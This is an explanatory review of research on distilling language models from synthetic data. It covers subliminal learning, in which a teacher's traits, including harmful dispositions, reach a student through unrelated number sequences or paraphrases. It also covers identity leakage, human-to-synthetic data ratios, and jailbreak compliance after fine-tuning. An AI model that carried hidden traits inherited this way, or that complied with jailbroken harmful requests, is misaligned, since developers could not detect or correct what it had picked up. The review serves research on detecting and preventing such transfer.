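In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

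*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter keeps only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Researchers then ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

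In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, the animal was an owl. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The same method passed on harmful dispositions from a teacher that had been fine-tuned to have them, even after Cloud's team removed numbers with negative associations. Code and mathematical reasoning could also transmit traits.

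A word filter could not have kept the student from picking up the teacher's preference for owls, because the data contained no words. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of every token the teacher writes, including digits. A student that is a copy of the same model can learn to reproduce those digits by making the same internal change that produced them, which also gives it the preference for owls.

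### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher share their starting parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that the teacher's own training moved it a small distance $\delta$ to $\theta_0+\delta$. For a given prompt, let the matrix $J$ describe how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step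 is $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher. A different prompt changes $J$ and the size of the step, but the squared length still can't be negative. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because it then has a different $J$ and a different gap to close.

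The theorem covers only a single small training step, and moving slightly towards the teacher need not produce any particular trait. In the animal experiments, the trait usually comes from an instruction in the prompt, which doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by the instruction to prefer an animal, and treated it as a steering vector. When they cancelled this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they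 added the shift without the instruction, the numbers still passed on the preference. Training shifted the student's activations in a closely matching way, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

This also explains some failures. Neither adding the vector to the original Qwen model nor training it on the teacher's numbers ever made it name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs as its favourite animal.

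### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning shortcut. LoRA freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. In their experiments, the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks, and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, and only with an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales the updates to each parameter separately. Most developers use such an optimiser, so this requirement offers them little protection.

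The students' preference also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one set of students with a prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT. Tested with the same prompt, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of their answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. The figure was 13.0 per cent without a system prompt and 0.9 per cent with the default prompt, which told the model it was Qwen. A deployed assistant often runs under a prompt that its developers didn't use in training, so hidden preferences of this kind may seldom show up. But an evaluation under one prompt could miss a preference that appears under another.

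More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil, trained students on its number sequences and asked the students 300 open questions. Model judges rated 10.7 per cent of answers unsafe after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0 per cent after 20,000 and 33.7 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction. Human judges gave slightly higher figures. In a separate test with preferences, they fixed the number of training rows at 60,000 and varied how many were distinct. The trait still grew stronger with more distinct examples, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase.

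A small trial may give false reassurance or point to the wrong trait. When Dong and colleagues trained students on few examples, the students often came to prefer an animal related to the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher told to love tigers produced students that liked lions. The teacher's favourite stood out from all the alternatives for only 2 of the 16 animals tested after 1,000 examples, but for 14 after 40,000. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 30 favourite colours, with a related colour sometimes gaining more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss such a change.

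The evidence conflicts on whether subliminal learning works when teacher and student start from different models. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector from OLMo 3, an open model, made number sequences written by Qwen harder to predict, whereas the matching Qwen vector made them easier. They conclude that subliminal learning doesn't carry over between models. Dong and colleagues trained students on data from teachers in other model families and found transfer, although it was weaker and noisier for animals and plants. In one test, they told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT. After training on 100,000 of the teacher's examples with every model name removed, a student built on Google's Gemma ranked GPT above the other candidate identities. Dong and colleagues' result is more direct because they trained actual students and compared each with a control. It means choosing a teacher from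 another family reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Subliminal learning is therefore probably a minor source of inherited habits for most developers who train on another company's model. It matters more when developers train on their own model's outputs, such as the reused rollouts in OpenAI's goblin loop. Deleting every example that mentions a creature might then leave some of the model's preference for creatures in place, but nobody has tested this.

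### From numbers to ordinary prose

Few developers train assistants on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested sentences. They gave a teacher model with a strong preference for a certain animal 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and told it to paraphrase them faithfully. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or below for fidelity, and further filters removed words connected with the animal. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

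Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher that had paraphrased the same sentences. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. In a second test, the sentences insulted the animal, for instance by calling dolphins vicious bullies, but the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

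The last result is relevant to the idea of countering a bad habit with examples that contradict it, because the student acquired the teacher's preference even though the training text contradicted it. But Gisler and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is a mechanical task, so training on it is unlikely to make a model adopt the views in the sentences. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of negative sentences about dolphins didn't make its students like dolphins any less. Examples in which the assistant states its own opinion might work better.

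It is hard to say how this fits with the finding that the effect needs low-rank training, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. They also trained and tested only one model.

*Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a real training pipeline. It collects step-by-step answers to science and mathematics questions from three versions of a teacher: the original, one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids harm. It keeps only the questions that all three versions answered correctly, and trains each student on one version's answers. The data contains no refusals or harmful requests. The paper concludes that such training can shift a student's behaviour. If so, checking answers for correctness isn't enough to keep out a teacher's attitudes, even when the questions don't call for them.

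### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Several methods can block subliminal learning, such as excluding from the loss the tokens on which teachers with different traits disagree, or cancelling the steering vector. Egan and colleagues observe that all of these require knowing the trait in advance, and propose a method that doesn't.

They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. Every dataset $j$ produces a change $\Delta_j$ in the model's parameters. The parts of these changes that reflect skills should differ from task to task, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should add nearly the same component each time. The estimated direction of the trait is

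$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary across datasets. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree. If one direction has an average change of 4 and a variance of 8, and another has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, they come out at 0.5 and 10, so the small but consistent component wins.

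Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including number sequences, news summaries and lists of people's names. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from that task's student. In every case they report, subtracting some amount of it removed the animal preference while the student still performed well on the task. Changing the model much further along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which gives developers a way to identify the hidden trait.

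The method changes the trained model rather than the data. It needs several datasets from the same teacher, and Egan and colleagues tried it only on one 7-billion-parameter model with low-rank training. It always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to inspect the result. It also relies on the trait being present everywhere, so it would probably miss a tic that appears only in jokes.

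### Claude's answers without Claude's name

A more familiar filter removes every mention of the teacher and its maker from the data, so that the student doesn't claim to be the teacher. In July 2026, a researcher tested whether this works. He took 1,000 everyday prompts from No Robots, collected answers from several teachers, and dropped anything that mentioned a model, a lab or AI. He then fine-tuned open models on each set and asked them 22 questions about their identity, repeating each question eight times. He used the human-written answers in No Robots as the control.

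The 32-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 3 called itself Claude in 52.8 per cent of samples after training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on the human answers. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it called itself GPT in 70.5 per cent of samples, compared with 45.5 per cent in the control. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect.

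Before any fine-tuning, the model claimed to be GPT in only 25.6 per cent of samples. Fine-tuning on the control's human-written answers raised that rate by 20 points, even though the answers never mentioned GPT, partly because the model now named some AI system more often. Teaching a base model to answer like an assistant seems to bring out whatever it already associates with assistants, whoever wrote the examples.

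The teacher's answers had a recognisable style, and the student probably connected that style with a name it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining data now includes a great deal of text by or about chatbots, and OLMo 3's contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. Two findings support this explanation. The effect was generally larger in base models with more recent pretraining data, and students tended to name an older, better-known model from their teacher's family. One Qwen student of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mechanism is probably different from that of subliminal learning, which works mainly between copies of the same model, because here teacher and student came from different companies.

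If style causes the effect, changing the style should remove it. To test this, the researcher chose three instruction-tuned models that had shown large effects and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman-style broken English, without formatting. The effect almost disappeared in two of the models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so the content or organisation of the answers must also have played some part.

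This is the clearest measurement of how much rewriting can remove, but the rewrite was far too drastic for a real assistant. A milder one would presumably remove less, as Sun and colleagues' paraphrases suggest.

The inherited identity also seems shallow. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3 per cent of samples, but it didn't adopt Claude's positions on politically sensitive questions about China. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, whereas Claude hedged in all five of its answers.

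A follow-up in August 2026 separated the model that wrote the answers from the model whose style they resembled. Researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three unlabelled examples, and trained 36 students on the results. A classifier's scores for the teachers' answers moved 13.7 points towards the imitated model on average, and its scores for the students' writing moved 10.6 points the same way. But the students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the same teacher's normal answers, a difference well within chance. They still claimed to be their actual teacher 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

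The students thus copied the borrowed style without the identity that usually goes with it. Style may still affect identity, because the imitations were only partial. For 35 of the 36 students, the classifier still gave its highest score to the model that had actually written the training answers. Enough of that model's own style may have survived the imitation to suggest its name, while the caveman rewrite destroyed it. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception, since when Gemini imitated Claude by name, the balance of the student's claims moved 28.4 points from Gemini towards Claude.

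The July experiment and most of the August one trained each student only once, so differences between particular teachers and students may not replicate. The August researchers repeated their strongest case, Gemini imitating GPT, with three training runs for each of three students. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change that could again be due to chance.

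## How much human-written data does a mixture need?

Unlike filters, human-written answers don't require a list of the teacher's habits, because people write in their own way about whatever the teacher got wrong or left out. But a developer has to pay for each answer, so will want to know how few are enough. The best-known experiment on this found that a very small number can make a large difference to accuracy on narrow tasks, but it didn't measure the spread of a teacher's quirks.

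### Replacing human examples step by step

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, replacing a growing share of the human examples while keeping the training set the same size. They used eight datasets, four for fact verification, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a claim, and four for answering questions about a passage. For every human example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a synthetic one from the same passage. The test questions and claims came from the original datasets.

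On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90 per cent of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10 per cent did a lot of harm. These are the question-answering results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Synthetic share | CoQA | FairyTaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
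| 25% | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

The scores are noisy. CoQA scores are lower with 50 per cent synthetic data than with 90 per cent, and ROPES scores are highest at 90 per cent, so gaps of a few points mean little. To look more closely at mixtures that were almost or entirely synthetic, Ashok and May trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 125 or 250 were human-written, and repeated each run three times. The averages were as follows.

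| Human examples in 5,000 | CoQA | FairyTaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 35.2 | 59.6 |
| 125 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 69.5 |
| 250 | 30.3 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 68.7 |

The first 125 human examples raised the score in all 12 comparisons, but the next 125 brought no consistent gain. The pattern also held for a different student model (Mistral 7B), for students with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers. It held in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, though performance fell sharply at different points in different languages. In a training set of 3,000, 75 human examples were enough to help. In a set of 1,000, human examples usually helped, but the results were unstable.

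### What is a human example worth?

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes $x$ and fitted a curve to the resulting performance $y$:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new performance $y^*$, and worked out how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to reach it:

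$$x^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

On WANLI, one of the fact-verification datasets, the 200 human examples were worth 17,671 additional synthetic ones on average. If a human example costs $c_H$ and a synthetic one $c_S$, the human examples are the cheaper way to get the same gain when

$$200\,c_H < 17{,}671\,c_S, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{c_H}{c_S} < 88$$

A human example is therefore worth buying at up to about 88 times the price of a synthetic one. Ashok and May state the ratio the other way round, recommending human annotation if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. This is evidently a slip, and 73 doesn't match their average either.

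| Dataset | Synthetic examples worth 200 human ones (mean) | Median | Break-even price ratio (mean) | Break-even price ratio (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 88 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 87 | 30 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 1,410 | 185 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | 6 | 1.2 |

The estimates vary so much partly because the formula contains an exponential. If $a_1$ is one point, measuring $y^*$ one point too high makes $x^*$ 2.7 times too large, and an error of three points makes it 20 times too large. On FEVER, performance had stopped improving with either kind of data, and some of the estimates were negative. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally. They suggest the huge figures for FairyTaleQA mean human data can sometimes raise performance to a level that synthetic data alone may never reach.

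The ratio looks less favourable to human data when compared with actual prices. Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic demonstrations cost about a cent each in 2023, which puts the break-even price for WANLI at about 85 cents per human example. Someone might write a one-sentence claim for that, but probably not a careful answer to a chat request. Short labels are cheaper still. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports paying less than $0.70 to try out three models and have one of them label 11,451 tweets. At 88 times that price per label, a human label could cost only about half a cent before synthetic labels became the better buy. The argument for human data is therefore strongest where more synthetic data has stopped helping, which can happen early. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), a study of synthetic fine-tuning data for the humanities and social sciences, Qwen3-8B's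 gains levelled off at about 23,000 examples on knowledge tests and about 46,000 on human-preference tests.

How many machine labels it takes to match one human label also depends on the task and the teacher. In the tweet study, models trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on the same number of machine labels, and 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than models trained on 7.6 times as many. But in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which is about detecting hate speech on TikTok, 3,800 labels from a GPT model worked as well as 3,800 human ones or slightly better, while labels from a Qwen model did slightly worse. With 24,774 GPT labels, at a tenth of the cost of the human ones, three of the four classifiers improved further. Neither study involved written answers.

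### Why would 125 examples be enough?

A human share of 2.5 per cent can't dilute a teacher's quirks much. If a teacher opens 60 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" and people never do, replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic answers with human ones lowers the rate to 58.5 per cent. Yet in Ashok and May's experiment the same share doubled the average score on CoQA, so the students must have learned something from the human examples other than a slightly different average.

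The drop in scores was probably due in part to the form of the answers, since the synthetic questions and answers were longer than the human ones. When synthetic data replaced the last tenth of CoQA's human examples, exact matches with the reference answer fell from 36.2 to 13.6 per cent. Ashok and May also used two looser measures, based on whether one text contains the other. One fell by about half while the other stayed at 58.2 per cent, as one would expect if the student still found the right answer about as often but surrounded it with extra words. On QAConv and ROPES both looser measures fell, so form can't be the whole explanation.

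The student may also have learned to answer synthetic-sounding questions in the teacher's style and human-sounding ones in a human style. The two were distinguishable because synthetic questions were longer and the synthetic text stayed closer to the wording of the passage. If so, a few human examples would have an effect far larger than their share of the mixture, because people wrote most of the test questions.

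Ashok and May also trained models on two fact-verification datasets and tested them on a third, and the results support this explanation. As the synthetic share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, accuracy fell from 70.0 to 64.4 per cent on WANLI, from 83.0 to 76.0 on FEVER and from 71.8 to 64.4 on SciFact. The human data was therefore better than the synthetic data even when it didn't come from the test dataset. But accuracy fell steadily, with no sharp drop when the last human data was removed. On WANLI, it fell by only half a point between 75 and 100 per cent synthetic. Ashok and May conclude that a small amount of human data has an outsized effect only when it comes from the same domain as the test. They did not run this check on question answering, where the sharpest drops occurred.

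This means the prompts in a small human-written set should resemble the requests users will send. A few hundred answers to other kinds of request may still help, but probably only in proportion to their number.

These experiments also did not fully separate human from synthetic data. Each request to GPT-3.5 included three human examples from the dataset, so even the purely synthetic sets drew on human writing. Ashok and May also had to tell the model whether to write a true or a false claim, because otherwise about 90 per cent of its claims were true, compared with 33 to 60 per cent in the original datasets. GPT-3 drafted WANLI's examples, and crowd workers then revised and labelled them. The figure of 17,671 therefore measures the value of human revision and labelling, and is only weak evidence about text that people write themselves.

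A more basic difference between these tasks and chat is that a model that only has to decide whether a claim is true has no opportunity to use a stock opening or a favourite metaphor. The experiment shows that a few human examples can restore accuracy on a familiar kind of question, but it doesn't show that they remove a teacher's verbal tics.

### Using human examples in the prompt

If a few human examples help mainly by showing what is wanted, they might have the same effect in the teacher's prompt. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) tests this for named entity recognition, which means marking names of people, places and the like in a text. The researchers put between 0 and 300 human-annotated examples in a model's prompt, had it annotate 2,000 texts, and trained a small model on those annotations. Performance rose until the prompt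 contained about 75 to 100 examples, then barely changed. That range is close to the 75 and 125 in Ashok and May's experiments, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

People can also write the prompts and have a model write the answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* and report state-of-the-art results, including in Japanese. They conclude that instruction tuning still needs human input. In their datasets, people choose and word the requests, which can fill gaps in what the training data covers but doesn't remove the teacher's phrasing, because the teacher still writes every answer.

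### People, one model or several

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary chat training. They took about 13,500 prompts from Dolly and compared three sets of answers: the originals by Databricks employees, a set written entirely by one Llama model, and a set in which four models of similar size each answered a randomly chosen quarter of the prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on these sets. Both models had already been trained as chat assistants, so the experiment shows how the data changes an existing chat model.

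The human answers averaged 79 tokens and the synthetic ones 243. People also used a wider vocabulary. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted the formula $V(n) = Kn^{\beta}$ to the number of different words in $n$ tokens of text. For a million tokens, their fitted values give about 64,000 different words in the human answers and 43,000 in those of Llama 3.1 8B.

The results for the 8B student were as follows.

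| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity of the student's output | Student's perplexity on human answers | Self-preference | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 | 0.258 | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| One model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 0.193 | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Four models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.159 | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | −0.013 | 47.2% | 54.5% |

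The first column of figures shows how predictable each student's answers were to the original Llama. Training on one model's answers made the student's output slightly more predictable. Answers from four models made it slightly less predictable, and human answers reduced predictability by far the most. Garbled text is also hard to predict, so this doesn't make the human-trained student the best of the four. The second column is easier to interpret because it shows how well each student predicts human writing. Training on four models' answers improved this ability, while training on one model's answers made it worse.

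In the one-model condition, however, the 8B student trained on its own answers. The 70B student's single teacher was also always a Llama, whether smaller, larger or the same model. The comparison between one teacher and several therefore also compares the student's own model family with a mixture of families. A single teacher from another company might have given results closer to those from four teachers. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having diverse sources from the effects of other differences between the sources.

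To measure self-preference, they had the students compare pairs of news summaries. The score is how strongly a student favoured Llama's summaries minus how strongly it favoured the alternatives, so zero means no preference. Training on human data removed the 8B student's self-preference, but the student then chose each of the four models' summaries, and the human ones, between 49 and 51 per cent of the time, as a random judge would. It may have lost its ability to judge along with its bias. The 70B student is better evidence that human data reduces self-preference, because it still distinguished clearly between summaries after that training, and its score fell from 0.238 to 0.060. Training on answers from four models of its own size lowered the score to 0.126, and training on its own answers lowered it to 0.179.

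The last two columns show how often harmful requests produced a seriously harmful answer, first for plain requests and then with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards. After training on human answers, the 8B student complied with almost half of the plain requests. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human text changes a model's output so much that it forgets its safety training. A Llama judge's average quality score for these answers also fell from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5, so many of the harmful ones would have been of little practical use. With jailbreaks, synthetic data did slightly more damage than human data and kept the answers fluent. Of the jailbroken answers that scored high on both harm and quality, 36.3 per cent came from the student trained on one teacher's data and 12.5 per cent from the student trained on human data.

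### Several teachers as a remedy

Using several teachers dilutes a tic that belongs to only one of them. If teacher $i$ writes a share $w_i$ of the answers and uses a phrase in a share $p_i$ of them, the phrase appears in a share

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

of the training set. Suppose one of four equal teachers opens 60 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" and the others never do. The rate in the mixture is 15 per cent. To get the same reduction with human answers that never use the word, people would have to write three-quarters of the data. But the other three teachers bring their own favourite phrases, so the student may end up with four weaker tics instead of one strong one. And as with gaps, a habit that all the teachers share stays as common as before.

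Using several teachers can also make a student less safe. When the 70B student in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment trained on answers from small models, it gave seriously harmful answers to 39.6 per cent of the jailbreaks with four teachers and 64.1 per cent with one. With the largest teachers, four were worse than one, at 50.8 per cent compared with 30.1 per cent. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model may follow its own policy on what to refuse, and that a mixture of policies gives the student conflicting signals, but they did not test this. A developer who uses several teachers for variety could reduce the risk by taking all answers to sensitive requests from one source, although that creates a different problem.

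### When style reveals the source

Mixing human and synthetic data can backfire if the two sources cover different kinds of cases. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, which looks at intent classification, the task of identifying what a user wants from their message, such as to change a booking. They had GPT-4.1 mini write training dialogues from a short definition of each intent.

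One comparison used two classifiers. The first was trained on synthetic data for every intent. The second was trained on synthetic data for just two intents and the same amount of human data for each of the others. The average F1 score on those two intents was 0.84 for the first classifier and 0.38 for the second. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and falls when a classifier misses cases of a class or wrongly assigns other cases to it.) The training data for the two intents came from the model in both setups, so the drop must come from using human data for the other intents.

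Abbasiantaeb and colleagues explain that the classifier learned to recognise GPT's style. In the mixed data, GPT wrote all the messages for two intents and humans wrote the rest, so the classifier could do well in training by telling GPT's polished prose from human writing. If one of those two intents is changing a booking, a real customer's "need to move my flight" sounds human, and the classifier assigns it to the wrong intent. When all the training data was synthetic, style carried no information about the intent, so the classifier had to rely on meaning.

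More varied synthetic data should weaken this cue. In a separate test on messages from a real travel service, a Llama classifier reached 66.0 per cent accuracy with plain synthetic data, 71.5 per cent when the prompts varied the topic and 75.1 per cent when they varied the user's writing style. In most cases, asking for varied styles at the start also worked better than rewriting the messages afterwards. The study covers one task and one teacher, so the size of these effects may differ for other tasks or teachers.

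Having people write the refusals, as advised, could produce the same kind of mixture, with one behaviour from people and everything else from a teacher. The analogy isn't exact, because the style that gave the classifier its cue was in the user's message, while a chat model's own style appears only in its answer. The risk is most direct if the prompts also come from different sources. If contractors write both the harmful requests and the refusals while a model writes the ordinary requests, the student could learn to refuse requests that sound human and accept polished ones. If only the answers come from different sources, the student can't use their style to decide whether to refuse before it starts writing. But it may still learn to associate refusing with one style and helping with another, so that a system prompt asking for a blunt, informal tone makes refusals more likely. Nobody appears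 to have tested either possibility.

A developer can weaken the cue by having each source write both kinds of answer. If a set of 10,000 examples contains 500 refusals and people write exactly those 500, the source of an example perfectly predicts whether it is a refusal. If people instead write 250 refusals and 250 helpful answers, half of the human-written examples are refusals, compared with 2.6 per cent of the synthetic ones, so the cue is weaker but still strong. To remove it completely, refusals would have to make up 5 per cent of each source, and a human set of 500 would then contain only 25 of them. This conflicts with the earlier finding that human examples fill a gap most efficiently when all of them show the missing behaviour. A sensible compromise is to collect both refusals and helpful answers from people for requests that look alike, because telling those requests apart depends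 most on their meaning.

### Share, count and weight

The obvious experiment would fine-tune one chat model on a fixed set of prompts, vary the share of answers written by people, and count how often the teacher's habits appear in each student. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this. Schaffelder and Gatt compared human and synthetic answers but never mixed them. The closest result is from Li and colleagues' work on preference leakage, in which a judge's bias towards its own student fell roughly in proportion to the share of synthetic answers replaced with human ones. This resembles the steady decline Ashok and May found on unfamiliar datasets rather than the sharp drop they found at the end.

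So the right measure of human data depends on its purpose. If the aim is to show the student a format or a kind of answer that it has never seen, the number of examples probably matters most, and a hundred or so can be enough. If the aim is to make a tic rarer, the share matters, and 2.5 per cent does almost nothing. (When training repeats over several rounds, the share needed to stop a tic from growing depends on how strongly selection favours it.)

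The human share of a mixture also depends on whether it is counted in examples or tokens. The SFT loss adds up tokens, so longer answers carry more weight. Human answers are shorter than synthetic ones in Schaffelder and Gatt's data, and at those lengths a mixture with 20 per cent human examples has only 7.5 per cent human tokens. People would have to write 44 per cent of the answers to supply 20 per cent of the tokens. Some training programs average the loss within each answer first, which gives every answer equal weight, so a developer should check which method the program uses.

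A developer with few human examples can repeat them or multiply their loss by a weight $w$. Either way, a human share $h$ acts like a share of

$$h_{\text{eff}} = \frac{wh}{1-h+wh}$$

With $h = 0.025$ and $w = 10$, the effective share is about 20 per cent. But the data still contains only 125 different human answers, and three passes over it would train the student on each one the equivalent of 30 times. The student may memorise these answers, including any tics their writers had.

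Evidence on repetition comes mostly from pretraining. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) finds that when web text is mixed with synthetic documents, the real text is worth repeating more than the synthetic text, though each repetition adds less than the one before. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same line of work, puts the best synthetic share at about 12.5 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 per cent for a 6-billion one. The 25 per cent was the largest share tested for the larger model, so its optimum may be higher. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model pretrained only on synthetic text beat identical models pretrained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 11 to 17 points. These studies show that the best mixture depends on the model and on what the human text contains, but they compare synthetic text with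 ordinary documents, so they don't give a figure for human-written answers in SFT.

A more careful kind of weighting uses human answers to correct the teacher's errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) proposes a way of choosing which machine labels people should check, and a change to the loss that makes up for the labels nobody checked. A standard correction from statistics illustrates the idea. Suppose the teacher answers all $N$ prompts, with answers $t_i$, and people answer a random fraction $\pi$ of them, with answers $h_i$. Let $r_i$ be 1 for prompts that people answered and 0 for the rest, and let $\ell$ be the loss on a single answer. Then

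$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell(t_i) + \frac{r_i}{\pi}\bigl(\ell(h_i)-\ell(t_i)\bigr)\right]$$

On average, this equals the loss that the student would have if people had answered every prompt, because $r_i/\pi$ averages to 1 and the teacher's terms cancel. The method is useful for labels but risky for long answers. If people answer one prompt in 50, the teacher's answer to each prompt they answered gets a weight of −49, so training pushes that answer's probability down hard. When Paech and colleagues removed the limit on their phrase training, this kind of pressure did a lot of damage.

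### Order, prompts and tests

A developer can mix human examples in throughout training or save them for a final stage. Later data tends to affect a model more, and Jang and colleagues found that further SFT can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify. Ending on human data might therefore remove more of a teacher's habits than mixing the same examples in, but it can also remove behavior the developer wants to keep. Schaffelder and Gatt's human condition was in effect a final stage of purely human data for a finished assistant, and it badly damaged the assistant's safeguards. Dolly has no category for refusals, so a final stage that included refusals might do less harm. Few studies compare the two approaches directly.

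Matching the prompts is simpler, and it keeps the student from associating each style with a topic. A developer can draw prompts at random from each category of request and send those to human writers, much as Schaffelder and Gatt divided theirs among the four models. It also helps if the writers and the teacher both answer a few hundred of the same prompts, because the human answers are the baseline for measuring how much the teacher overuses a phrase.

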